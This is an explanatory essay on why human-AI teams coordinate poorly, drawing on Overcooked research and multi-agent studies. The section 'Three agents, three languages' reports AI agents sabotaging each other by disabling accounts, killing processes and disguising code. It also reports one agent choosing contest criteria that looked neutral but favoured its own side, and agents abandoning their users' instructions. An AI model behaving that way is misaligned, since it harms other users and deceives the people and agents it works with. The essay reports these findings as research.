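# Why Human-AI Teams Coordinate Poorly: Misalignment, Incompatible Policies and Missed Signals

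## What it takes for two partners to act together

A human-AI team is made up of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work on the same task and affect each other's results. Such a team can do badly even when each member is good at the job. The partners may have different goals (misalignment), they may share a goal but act in ways that do not fit together (incompatible policies), or one may miss what the other is trying to convey (missed signals). Most of the direct evidence on these failures comes from a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup together.

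One scene from that game shows why the causes are hard to tell apart. A long counter divides a kitchen, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other. The person puts two onions on the counter, one after the other, within reach of the AI agent. The agent walks past both, goes round to the dispenser and fetches its own. Biswas, Palod and colleagues found in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) that agents built for this game often ignore onions offered in this way, but watching an agent do so doesn't reveal why.

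Training may have rewarded the agent only for onions it delivered itself, so it would leave the person's onions on the counter even if it knew what they were for. This is misalignment, meaning that the partners rank outcomes differently. Alternatively, the agent may receive the same reward as the person but have learned to cook with copies of itself that always fetched their own onions. Its routine works well with such partners but doesn't include handovers, so the two policies are incompatible. A third possibility is that the agent has a good routine for cooking what a partner hands over, but the onion on the counter didn't trigger it. This is a missed signal, an available cue about what a partner intends or needs that an agent able to respond did not notice, understand or use.

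### The kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues simplified the commercial game Overcooked so that its only objects are onions, dishes and soups. At each timestep, each player moves up, down, left or right, stays still, or interacts with whatever is directly in front of them. The players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Every player then receives 20 points, no matter who did the work. Onions and dishes never run out, but each player and each counter square can hold only one object at a time.

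*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) distinguishes two levels at which players must coordinate. They must divide the jobs sensibly, because if only one soup is cooking and both cooks go for a dish, one trip is wasted. They must also move without bumping into each other.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that stress these levels differently. Cramped Room is so small that collisions are the main problem. In Coordination Ring, the players travel between opposite corners of a loop and need to agree on a direction. Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a better position for some jobs than for others. Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the kitchen from the opening scene, a cook can carry onions all the way round or hand them across the middle. Handing them across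 is quicker but, as Biswas and colleagues point out, riskier, because the onion is no use if nobody picks it up.

### Policies, rewards and conventions

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation, given what it has observed. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, define it as a function from everything the agent has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. Biswas and colleagues use a slimmer definition, from the current state of the game to an action. The difference matters to the person at the counter. An agent whose policy takes in the history can work out from four onions in a row that its partner has a habit of passing, whereas an agent that reads only the present state has the onions to go on and nothing else. Either way the onions are part of its input, because the game hides nothing from the players. Whatever goes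 wrong in the opening scene, the agent's sensors are not at fault. (A human player can of course overlook something in plain view.)

The reward is shared when all players receive the same number for the same event, as they do for a served soup. Write *R*(*s*, *a*) for the reward the team gets when the players together take actions *a* in state *s*. The value of a pair of policies is then the expected sum of these rewards over one episode:

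*J*(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

This quantity is defined only for a pair of policies. Carroll and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes its human opponent will play perfectly and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the game with a shared payoff, the agent again assumes perfect play and heads for the branch worth 8, but the human turns the other way and both get 1, the worst possible outcome. A mistake that would help the agent if an opponent made it hurts both players when a partner makes it, especially if the agent did not allow for it.

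A best response to a partner is a policy that makes *J* as large as possible with that partner. The best response may differ from one partner to another, so developers often train an agent against a population of partners and maximise its average score over them. Sriraman and colleagues note that such an agent may do worse with a particular partner than an agent trained for that partner would, because it has to find out during play whom it is dealing with.

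Two partners can often work together equally well in several ways, as long as both adopt the same one. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles such a choice, such as driving on the right. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) still uses the term in this sense. Sriraman and colleagues make conventions measurable by treating each one as a set of policies that score well when paired with each other. One policy can belong to several sets, much as a bilingual speaker can talk to two communities, and some conventions lead to higher scores than others.

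Conventions are easy to confuse with rules. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) illustrates the difference with the example of playing basketball with a new friend. Neither player has to relearn the game, but both have to learn how the other plays it. In the kitchen game, the rules require three onions for soup, while partners may treat an onion on the middle counter as meant for the other player, a convention that the game doesn't enforce. Conventions are also hard to identify from outside. Fukushima and Puphal observe that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that some convention was in use, but not which one.

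### Two cooks, two routines

In an invented example, two cooks can each follow one of two routines. Under "carry", a cook fetches onions and takes them to the pot alone. Under "pass", one cook hands onions over the counter and the other cooks them, with their roles determined by where they stand. The numbers are the team's score.

| | Partner passes | Partner carries |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook passes** | 10 | 3 |
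| **Cook carries** | 3 | 8 |

If both cooks carry, they score 8. If one of them switches to passing, onions pile up on a counter the partner never visits, and the score falls to 3. If both pass, they score 10, but the score also falls to 3 if one goes back to carrying. Neither cook can raise the score by changing alone, so both matched pairs are stable (game theorists call them Nash equilibria).

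A shared goal does not determine whether two cooks both pass or both carry. Even if both would prefer to score 10 by passing, they can keep carrying and scoring 8, because a cook who switches alone lowers the score to 3. Carrying therefore does not prove that a cook prefers the lower score. If the partner passes with probability *p*, passing yields 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average, and carrying yields 3*p* + 8(1 − *p*). Passing has the higher average only when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. A cook who has no idea what the partner will do, and so puts *p* at one half, should pass, but one who has watched the partner carry onions for ten minutes should carry.

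Miscoordination is how far partners with a shared goal fall short of the best joint result they could reach, whatever the cause. In the table, a mismatched pair falls short by 7 points and a pair of carriers by 2, even though the carriers' choices don't conflict. Each cell holds a single number because the cooks share the reward. Representing a misaligned partner would require a second set of numbers, different enough from the first to change what that partner chooses.

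### Side by side or together

The two carriers want the same soups and keep out of each other's way, but neither helps the other. They therefore fall short of goal-directed cooperation, which means acting so that a partner's contribution to a shared goal becomes possible or more effective, as when one cook puts an onion where the other can use it.

Philosophers of action have spent decades trying to distinguish acting together from merely acting alongside one another. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes an example from Margaret Gilbert in which people on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another to avoid colliding, but are not walking together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells John Searle's example of strangers in a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements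 as part of a performance. For Searle, the difference lies in what the runners intend.

Michael Bratman's account of acting together dates from his 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity". As Hoffman (2003) summarizes it in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, the paper starts from mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support, then adds that the partners' subplans must mesh. A subplan is one partner's own plan for carrying out what they both intend. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, their subplans do not mesh because they cannot both succeed. Subplans can mesh without being alike, and they should differ when, for example, one partner passes onions to the other in a kitchen.

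The partners must also intend their subplans to mesh. Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, quotes Bratman's requirement that they act "in accordance with and because of meshing subplans", and adds that plans that fit from start to finish only by chance do not make a joint action. In his later restatement, Bratman gives the example of a traveller who intends that two people go to Boston together and knows that the other cannot manage the luggage. Consistency gives the first traveller a reason to help, since the other's arrival is part of the plan. Goal-directed cooperation has the same structure, so a cook's goals come to include the partner's contribution.

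Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for acting together, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might also make it possible. Applying such conditions to AI agents meets the objection that robots cannot commit to anything. In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) leave open whether a robot can bear an obligation and ask when people and robots behave as though a commitment held, for instance when a person counts on a robot's contribution because the goal depends on it. The same approach lets us define commitment and responsiveness in Overcooked without taking a view about machine minds. An agent is committed if it keeps choosing what serves the team's soups when something else is on offer, and responsive if its actions change with its partner's in ways that help make the soups.

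On this reading, Bratman's conditions roughly match the three causes of poor teamwork. The match helps in sorting failures, but Bratman does not propose it.

Incompatible policies correspond best to subplans that do not mesh, but the match is loose. Two policies can mesh through training or luck without either agent being disposed to make them mesh again if they stop. Such a pair may score 10 and still not be acting together in Bratman's sense. The house painters' brushwork would also look the same whether their subplans failed to mesh or they were misaligned. If the painter with the green paint merely assumed that green was the plan, the problem is one of meshing, but if that painter would rather leave the house bare than see it purple, the partners are misaligned.

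Misalignment roughly corresponds to a lack of commitment to the joint activity. Bratman lets partners join in for different reasons, so a person who plays for fun and an agent trained for points are not misaligned just because their reasons differ. Commitment can also end while the partners still share a goal, because in Bratman's account each partner's intention lasts only as long as the other's, other things equal. For example, a person who passes onions to an agent that leaves them untouched for a minute may stop passing them, even though the person wants the soups as much as before.

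An agent that misses its partner's signals fails at mutual responsiveness, but an agent can also be unresponsive without missing a signal. One that notices the onion but has no routine for using it is unresponsive because of its policy. Failures of mutual support can come from any of the three causes. An agent may fail to help because it ranks outcomes differently, because its routine leaves no room for helping, or because it didn't understand that its partner needed help.

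Bratman's 1992 account also requires common knowledge, meaning that each partner knows of the joint plan, knows that the other knows, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, argue that a related and widely held requirement, common belief, is too strong when partners act at different times. In their example, a general lays traps behind an enemy camp and moves on, leaving a soldier to inform a second general, who does not yet know that the enemy is there. A false report then convinces the first general that the second will never come, but the second arrives, attacks and wins because of the traps. The two generals never held the same belief at the same time about what they were doing. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that they still acted jointly, because each held the right beliefs about the other when it was their turn to act.

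Passing an onion works the same way. The person who puts it down doesn't have to assume that the agent has already noticed it, only that the agent will eventually treat it as an onion for the pot. An agent that walks past the onion may still come back for it twenty timesteps later.

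## Misalignment: partners who want different outcomes

If the agent never comes back for the onions, it and the person may be misaligned, meaning that they rank outcomes differently. The test is whether one partner would still choose against the team's goal if it were fully informed and able to serve that goal. Suppose the agent knew that the person had left the onions for the pot, and it had a working routine for cooking what a partner hands over. If it would still walk to the dispenser, it is misaligned, but if it would pick up the onions, the problem is its routine or a cue that it missed.

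A recording of the game isn't enough to answer the question, because the test concerns what the agent would do under other circumstances. An AI agent's developers at least know which reward they used in training, but that reward is only a guide to what the agent pursues, since training can leave it with habits that the reward doesn't favour. The test also requires a goal to measure choices against. In the kitchen game this is normally the points for served soups, but the right goal is less obvious when the person cares about something besides points.

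### Identical goals and merely similar ones

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. Agents that have the same goal and still fail to cooperate are miscoordinating. Agents that fail to cooperate and have different goals are in conflict. (Their remaining category, collusion, covers agents that cooperate where they ought to compete, as in a market.)

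Agents have the same goal, in the strict sense used here, only if their preferences over outcomes are identical. Teammates who win or lose a prize together meet this requirement. Two agents who both want a prize only one can win do not, because their preferences are symmetric but each prefers a different outcome. The kitchen game gives its players identical rewards, since both earn points for every soup. If each cook earned points only for soups they served themselves, the cooks would compete for every finished soup, even though their reward rules would be worded identically.

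Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly overlap. An outcome is off the frontier if another would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Users of a shared natural resource who exhaust it are in conflict in this sense, even if they are never hostile to each other. Hammond and colleagues class incompatible strategies separately, as miscoordination. Gaps in information can lead to either failure, depending on whether the agents' goals agree, so finding that one partner lacked a fact doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

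Better AI may also affect the two failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, whereas greater ability may make conflict worse. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents "failing incompetently" because they are unreliable from agents that "fail competently" by skillfully pursuing their own goals.

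People rarely have identical preferences. Two players on the same sports team both want to win the match, but each may also want to score the winning point. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by extending the term "miscoordination" to partners whose goals are nearly the same, which raises the question of how similar the goals must be.

### How large a difference has to be

The two cooks can each pass onions or carry them. The team scores 10 if both pass, 8 if both carry and 3 if they differ. Suppose one cook is an AI agent that gets a private bonus, *b*, whenever it carries, and the other is a human who cares only about the team's score.

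With a bonus of 2, an agent that knows the human will pass gets 10 for passing and 3 + 2 = 5 for carrying, so it passes. If it knows the human will carry, it carries, as it would without the bonus. The partners' goals now differ, but the agent's choices don't change. When the agent knows the human will pass, it carries only if the bonus exceeds 7. With a bonus of 8, it gets 11 for carrying and 10 for passing, so it carries and the team scores 3.

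More information can't help the agent at that point, because it already knows what the human will do. Telling the human what the agent will do helps in part. If the human knows the agent is going to carry, the human can carry too, which raises the score from 3 to 8. The team still can't get the last 2 points as long as the agent collects its bonus.

A small bonus can still do harm when the agent is unsure of its partner. Without a bonus, passing is better when the probability *p* that the human passes is above 5/12. Since the bonus adds *b* to the value of carrying whatever the human does, passing is now better only when

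*p* > (5 + *b*) / 12

| Agent's bonus for carrying | Value to the agent of passing when the human passes | Value to the agent of carrying when the human passes | Agent passes if it puts the chance that the human passes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 58% |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 92% |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | never |

An agent that thinks the human is equally likely to pass or carry would pass without a bonus, but a bonus of 2 would lead it to carry. If the human then passes, the team loses 7 points. If the agent had known the human would pass, it would have passed too, even with the bonus, so information alone would have prevented the loss.

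The threshold of 7 also assumes that the human will pass whatever the agent does. If the human instead adopts the agent's routine, the agent is choosing between both passing, worth 10 to it, and both carrying, worth 8 + *b*, so any bonus above 2 makes it carry. With an agent whose bonus is 6, the team would therefore score 10 points if the human always passes but only 8 if the human adapts to the agent. Applying the test for misalignment requires specifying how the partner will respond as well as what the agent knows.

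### Motivation losses and failed alliances

In human teams, the private bonus is often just the effort a member saves by doing less. In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus "process loss", an equation that *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* reproduces. Potential productivity is the most the group could produce, given its resources and the demands of its task. Process loss includes coordination loss, which arises when members' contributions combine badly, and motivation loss, which arises when members contribute less than they could.

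Experiments have found that groups lose output through both poor coordination and reduced effort. When people pull a weight together, the average pull per person falls as the group grows. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, attribute this largely to members not pulling hardest at the same moment. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked people to clap and shout, and found that individuals made less effort in a group than alone, even after accounting for losses from poor coordination.

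Only some motivation losses in groups are misalignment. Stroebe, Diehl and Abakoumkin describe an economic theory that attributes these losses to people having different incentives in a group than alone. Someone who knows the group needs more effort but prefers to rest while others work wants a different outcome from the group. But Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck also list the "sucker effect", in which members hold back because they expect others to do so. If that expectation is false, correcting it may be enough to restore their effort, in which case the partners were never misaligned. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck also describe experiments by Williams and Karau in which people worked harder than they did alone when the task mattered to them and they thought their partner was weak.

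Some failures don't fit clearly under either heading. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck add a third kind of loss, in which the group makes its members less capable, for instance when one person's idea narrows what the others think of. They leave unclassified a well-known failure in "hidden profile" tasks, where the facts that all members know favour a poor option and the facts that favour the best one are scattered among individuals. Most groups choose badly in these tasks, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck found no solid evidence on whether coordination, motivation or capability was the cause.

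Management researchers make a similar distinction between cooperation and coordination in alliances between firms. Studies of these alliances often report failure rates well above 50 per cent, and *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012) argues that scholars attribute too many of these failures to conflicting interests. The paper defines cooperation as the joint pursuit of agreed goals, in line with a shared understanding of what each partner contributes and gains, and coordination as the deliberate alignment or adjustment of the partners' actions to achieve those goals. Cooperation fails when interests diverge, and the remedies include contracts, monitoring and the threat of a damaged reputation. Coordination can fail even between firms with the best intentions, because managers overlook how tasks depend on each other or because existing routines are hard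 to change. To prevent this, firms need clearer roles, shared conventions and people who keep the two sides in touch.

However, the two definitions overlap. Two firms may want the same result but understand their agreement differently, so that each delivers what it believes it promised. They lack the shared understanding that cooperation requires, even though their interests don't diverge. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that partners' expectations can differ in this way and that communication can reconcile them, which makes this seem like a coordination problem. They also note that economists often use "coordination failure" for what they themselves would call a cooperation problem. A clearer test is what the firms would do once they understood each other. If each would then deliver what the other expected, they were not misaligned.

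### The cook who wants tomatoes

A case from Overcooked is harder to classify. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) added a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where an order calls for either three onions or three tomatoes. Onion soup is the better way to score because the tomatoes are so far away. The researchers trained an agent by fictitious co-play, which first builds a pool of agents through self-play (practice with a copy of themselves), then trains a new agent to work with the whole pool. Every agent in the pool had settled on onion soup, so the new agent learned to cook only that. When its partner was making tomato soup, it added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

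Yu and colleagues present this as a matter of human preference, since a person may dislike onions. The agent's fault, though, looks more like a habit than a preference. Its reward came from served soups, and it gained nothing by spoiling a pot of tomatoes. A fully informed and capable agent with that reward would have added a tomato or left the pot alone.

Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), supports this reading. The researchers give simulated partners tastes of their own by attaching random weights, *w*, to events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. If φ records which events occur when the players take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in state *s*, a partner's hidden reward is

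*R*_w(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) = φ(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) · *w*

Each of these partners learns to maximise its hidden reward while playing with an agent that maximises the ordinary points. The researchers discard partners that behave too much alike and add an equal number of agents trained on points alone. They then train the final agent to score as many ordinary points as possible when playing with this mixed pool.

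With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the agent trained by fictitious co-play scored an average of 15.6, and two other methods reached 20.1 and 23.3. The HSP agent scored 277.9. Yu and colleagues kept its reward the same as theirs but changed the partners it trained with. Such a large gain with the same goal is strong evidence that the older agents lacked a suitable policy.

The effect was smaller with people. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely and then tried to score as high as possible. In the scoring stage in Distant Tomato, the other agents averaged 0.37 to 0.41 wrong additions to pots that already held tomatoes, compared with 0.21 for the HSP agent. Only the HSP agent ever added a tomato correctly, 1.41 times on average.

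It is less clear whether the people themselves acted from preference. Some leaned towards tomatoes even after the researchers had asked for high scores, perhaps because they liked tomatoes better or perhaps because they hadn't noticed that onions were quicker. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy there is some hidden reward under which that policy is part of an equilibrium, so behaviour alone can't distinguish a preference for tomatoes from a habit of fetching them. The result is weaker than it may sound, because a reward that never varies makes every policy equally good. It justifies modelling habits as preferences, but it doesn't show that people have those preferences.

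A person who kept choosing tomatoes after seeing how much faster onion soup earns points would meet the test for ranking the outcomes differently. Which partner is misaligned then depends on the goal. If the team exists to score points, the person's choice works against that goal. If the agent is there to assist the person, it should cook tomatoes. Yu and colleagues lean toward this second view, treating people's own judgement of the agents as a more fundamental measure than the score.

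### Three agents, three languages

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a clearer case of misalignment, although every participant was an AI agent. In one experiment, three copies of the same model worked on one program, the server side of an application written in Python. Each copy had instructions to convert the program to a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran 120 of these four-hour episodes with each model.

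With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and turned to sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. The program could be converted to only one of the three languages, so the agents' instructions would have conflicted even if each agent had known the others' instructions. Each agent wanted its own language to win, so their goals were symmetric but not identical. Because all three were copies of the same model, this difference came only from their instructions.

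Some agents worked out that the others had contradictory orders and were not hostile, so they removed their own malicious code, left apologies in the project's files and asked for a human to step in. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

A truce did not give all the users what they wanted. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust. It won, and the losers handed over the program and abandoned their own users' instructions. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, sabotage that leaves the program unusable is conflict, because every user would be better off without it. A settlement that satisfies one user and disappoints two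 may not be, since any other choice of language would disappoint the satisfied user. Hammond and colleagues also warn that aligning each agent with its own user can't prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge, and these agents ended their conflict by giving up part of that alignment.

The experiment only partly supports the worry that more capable agents will fight harder. Mythos 5 was the model most likely to reach a truce, but Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before settling with them.

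### Misalignment as a name for poor communication

Some research on teams of AI agents uses "misalignment" to mean something other than wanting different outcomes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven popular frameworks for building teams out of large language models and classifies their failures in a scheme called MAST. One of its categories is "inter-agent misalignment". *ToMAS* (2026), which presents a test of how well such agents understand one another, explains the category as failures to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. Agents with the same goal can fail in all these ways, so a high count of "inter-agent misalignment" doesn't show that the agents wanted different things.

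Anthropic's version of the hidden-profile task shows how much the two meanings can differ. Groups of four AI agents had to choose the better of two options, such as job candidates, when the facts they all had pointed to the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent. These groups failed to combine what their members knew, which fits the MAST label. Yet a single agent given all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

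## Incompatible policies: a shared goal pursued in ways that do not fit

Partners who want the same outcome and each know a way to achieve it can still interfere with each other's work. When a cook who passes onions is paired with one who carries them, each routine is sound on its own, but the two don't fit together. Whether a policy is compatible therefore depends on the partner's policy.

### Measuring the fit

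Researchers measure this incompatibility by comparing an agent's score in self-play with its score in cross-play, where it is paired with a separately trained agent. In the cooks' table, matched pairs average (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 and mixed pairs score 3, so the cross-play gap is 9 − 3 = 6 points. In a real kitchen, the score may also depend on where each cook stands, so Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, average cross-play scores over both arrangements.

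The gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and with each other means little without the scores, since agents that stand still all game have a gap of zero. Chirra and colleagues report an example from one kitchen in OvercookedV2, a harder successor to the original game. Agents trained by fictitious co-play averaged 22 points with themselves and 1 with each other, while agents trained by plain self-play averaged 172 and 36. The self-play agents had a larger gap, 136 points compared with 21, but scored higher with both kinds of partner.

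Definitions also differ in how well a mixed pair has to do to count as compatible. *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) made compatibility a training target in a method called LIPO. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) restates the earlier paper's criterion, under which two policies have compatible conventions if they score at least as much together as in self-play. This is a strict standard, since two good players who lose a few seconds adjusting to each other would fail it.

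Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, allow some tolerance, ε. They take the highest score an agent can reach with any partner, α, and count a teammate as ε-compatible if

*J*(agent, teammate) ≥ (1 − ε) α

The passer's best score is 10, so with a tolerance of 0.2 it needs a partner with whom it scores at least 8. With the carrier, it scores only 3. Whether the two cooks' policies count as compatible can depend on whose best score is used for the comparison, because 3 points is 30 per cent of the passer's best score but 37.5 per cent of the carrier's.

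### Why incompatible policies cannot be alike

Charakorn and colleagues proved that incompatible policies are not similar, and Yuan and colleagues extended the result to agents that meet a series of new teammates. Two possible teammates for the same agent are ε-similar if, whatever policy the agent follows, every possible course of play, τ, is equally likely with either teammate, to within a fraction ε.

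An agent's expected score is the sum, over all courses of play, of the probability *P*(τ) times the points earned, *G*(τ). Suppose that swapping one teammate for another lowers no probability by more than the fraction ε, and that no course of play earns negative points. The expected score then can't fall by more than that fraction either:

*J*(agent, new teammate) = Σ *P*′(τ) *G*(τ) ≥ (1 − ε) Σ *P*(τ) *G*(τ) = (1 − ε) *J*(agent, old teammate)

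Two teammates are not ε-similar if pairing them, instead of matching partners, lowers the score by more than a fraction ε. When a carrier replaces a passer's matching partner, the score falls from 10 to 3, a 70 per cent drop, so the passing and carrying policies are not ε-similar for any ε below 0.7.

This is useful to anyone who wants a varied set of practice partners. Asking agents simply to behave differently can produce trivial differences. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, give the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at a different moment instead of learning a new way to walk. LIPO uses the task's own score to rule such differences out. It trains policy *A* to do well with itself and badly with an existing policy *B*, by maximising

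*J*(*A*, *A*) − λ *J*(*A*, *B*)

where λ sets how much failure with *B* is worth. In a larger population, LIPO subtracts the highest score that *A* reaches with any other member.

The converse of the theorem does not hold, because policies can differ a great deal and still be compatible. Charakorn and colleagues add a separate term to their objective to capture such variations. The standard of similarity is also strict, because small differences multiply over a game. If one policy is 1 per cent less likely than another to make each move in a sequence of 400, it is about 98 per cent less likely to complete the whole sequence. Two incompatible policies may therefore look nearly identical at any given step.

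### Good with copies, poor with strangers

In the best-known demonstration with people, published in 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained agents for the five original Overcooked kitchens. Some learned through self-play and others in a small population whose members practised together. Both types scored highly with partners from their own training but lower with a model that imitated recorded human play. The researchers also recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with a model that imitated human players scored significantly higher than those trained through self-play or in the population.

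The comparison between agents is stronger evidence of incompatible policies than the drop in score. People are slower and clumsier at this game than trained agents, so a team with a human in it may score less even if the policies fit perfectly. But all the agents earned the same reward for soup and played with people from the same pool, so one agent's higher scores are good evidence that its policy suited people better than the others did.

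Hammond and colleagues describe a starker failure in a team made only of AI agents. Two language models acted as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Models trained on opposite yielding rules failed in 31 of 40 runs. Models without this training failed in only 2 of 40, so the task was evidently easy for the underlying models. The trained drivers had the same goal, and each had learned a rule that works wherever everyone follows it.

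Low cross-play scores can also arise without a clash between two conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original kitchens are inadequate for testing coordination with strangers, because most failures there come from poor coverage in training. A new partner's moves take the agent into positions it has never practised, where it plays badly whatever its partner is trying to do. The two policies are still incompatible by the definition used here, but more varied practice would fix the problem without a common convention.

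One way to provide that practice is to mix unfamiliar positions into self-play training. In figures that Chirra and colleagues reproduce from the OvercookedV2 benchmark, this raised the average cross-play score from 36 to 112 in one kitchen but did not help in another, where the average was −12 before and −16 after. Scores can be negative because serving the wrong dish loses points. The benchmark's new kitchens restrict what each player can see, so an agent sometimes has to infer what it needs to know from its partner's behaviour.

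### Other-Play and its limits

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed a method for it called Other-Play, which they illustrated with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look identical and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9.

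An agent trained through self-play learns to choose one of the nine identical levers, since its copy always chooses the same one. Chance during training determines which one. Two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points.

Other-Play prevents this by relabelling the game for one of the players during training. A relabelling, φ, swaps things that the rules treat identically, such as the nine levers. The agent then maximises its average score over all such relabellings:

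*J*_OP(π) = E_φ[ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

A habit of pulling the third lever from the left no longer helps, because the partner's version of that lever could be any of the nine. The lever worth 0.9 points stays the same under every relabelling, so both agents choose it. They score 0.1 points less than they would by matching on one of the other nine levers, but they have no way to agree on which one.

Other-Play depends on knowing which parts of a game are interchangeable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that it may reduce to ordinary self-play when a game has no symmetries or nobody knows what they are. This problem arises with passing and carrying onions, because neither routine is a relabelled version of the other. Without a symmetry to use, Other-Play does not steer an agent away from carrying once it has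 settled on it, and if both routines were worth 10 points, it would give the agent no reason to choose one over the other.

Even when the symmetries are known, several policies may tie for the highest Other-Play score and still be incompatible with each other, so two independent training runs may pick different ones. A further rule could break the tie, but both developers would have to adopt the same rule, and Other-Play was meant to avoid the need for such arbitrary agreements.

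Other-Play does little to help agents coordinate in the six newer kitchens of the OvercookedV2 benchmark. Depending on the kitchen, its agents averaged between 121 and 175 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only between −11 and 62 when paired with each other. Some of these kitchens require partners to form a convention during play. Chirra and colleagues say methods like Other-Play don't support this because they produce a fixed strategy.

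### Practising with the hardest partners

Many training methods build a population of strategies and try to raise its average score. That average can rise while some pairs of strategies still work very badly together. To find these pairs during training, Li and colleagues represent the population as a graph, where each point is a strategy and each connecting line shows how well two strategies score together.

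Suppose a third cook, an adapter, joins the passer and the carrier. The adapter spends a little time working out its partner's approach and then adopts it.

| | Passer | Carrier | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passer** | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| **Carrier** | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| **Adapter** | 9 | 7 | 9 |

A second graph, the preference graph, keeps only one arrow from each strategy, pointing to the partner with which it scores highest other than itself. The passer and the carrier both point to the adapter, and the adapter points to the passer. If *I* is the number of arrows pointing to a strategy and *n* is the size of the population, its preference centrality is

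η = 1 − *I* / (*n* − 1)

A low preference centrality is good, despite the name. The adapter has a value of 0 because every other strategy scores best when paired with it, while the passer has 0.5 and the carrier has 1. Li and colleagues also applied the measure to an older method, maximum-entropy population training (MEP), which rewards a pool of agents for varied behaviour. They found that average scores kept improving, but many strategies did better with early members of the pool than with new ones.

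Their remedy, a framework called COLE, adds one strategy to the population at a time. A simulator first works out the score of every pair. A solver then estimates how much each strategy contributes to groups drawn from the population and gives those that cooperate badly a higher probability, φ, of serving as practice partners. The new strategy, *s*, trains to maximise its average score, *w*, with these partners, plus a weighted share of its score with itself:

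E_{p∼φ}[ *w*(*s*, *p*) ] + β *w*(*s*, *s*)

It then joins the population, and the cycle starts again. The version Li and colleagues tested with people used three parts practice with difficult partners to one part self-play. Dropping self-play helped in some kitchens but hurt cooperation with skilled partners. In one recorded game, an agent trained without it blocked an expert partner for about 11 seconds, and the pair took another 7 to recover.

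Li and colleagues prove that the process converges to a strategy that the others prefer, at least locally. The proof assumes that every round of training produces one of the *k* most preferred strategies, but whether training does this is much of what a developer would want to know. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail if *k* is small and that progress is slow if *k* is large.

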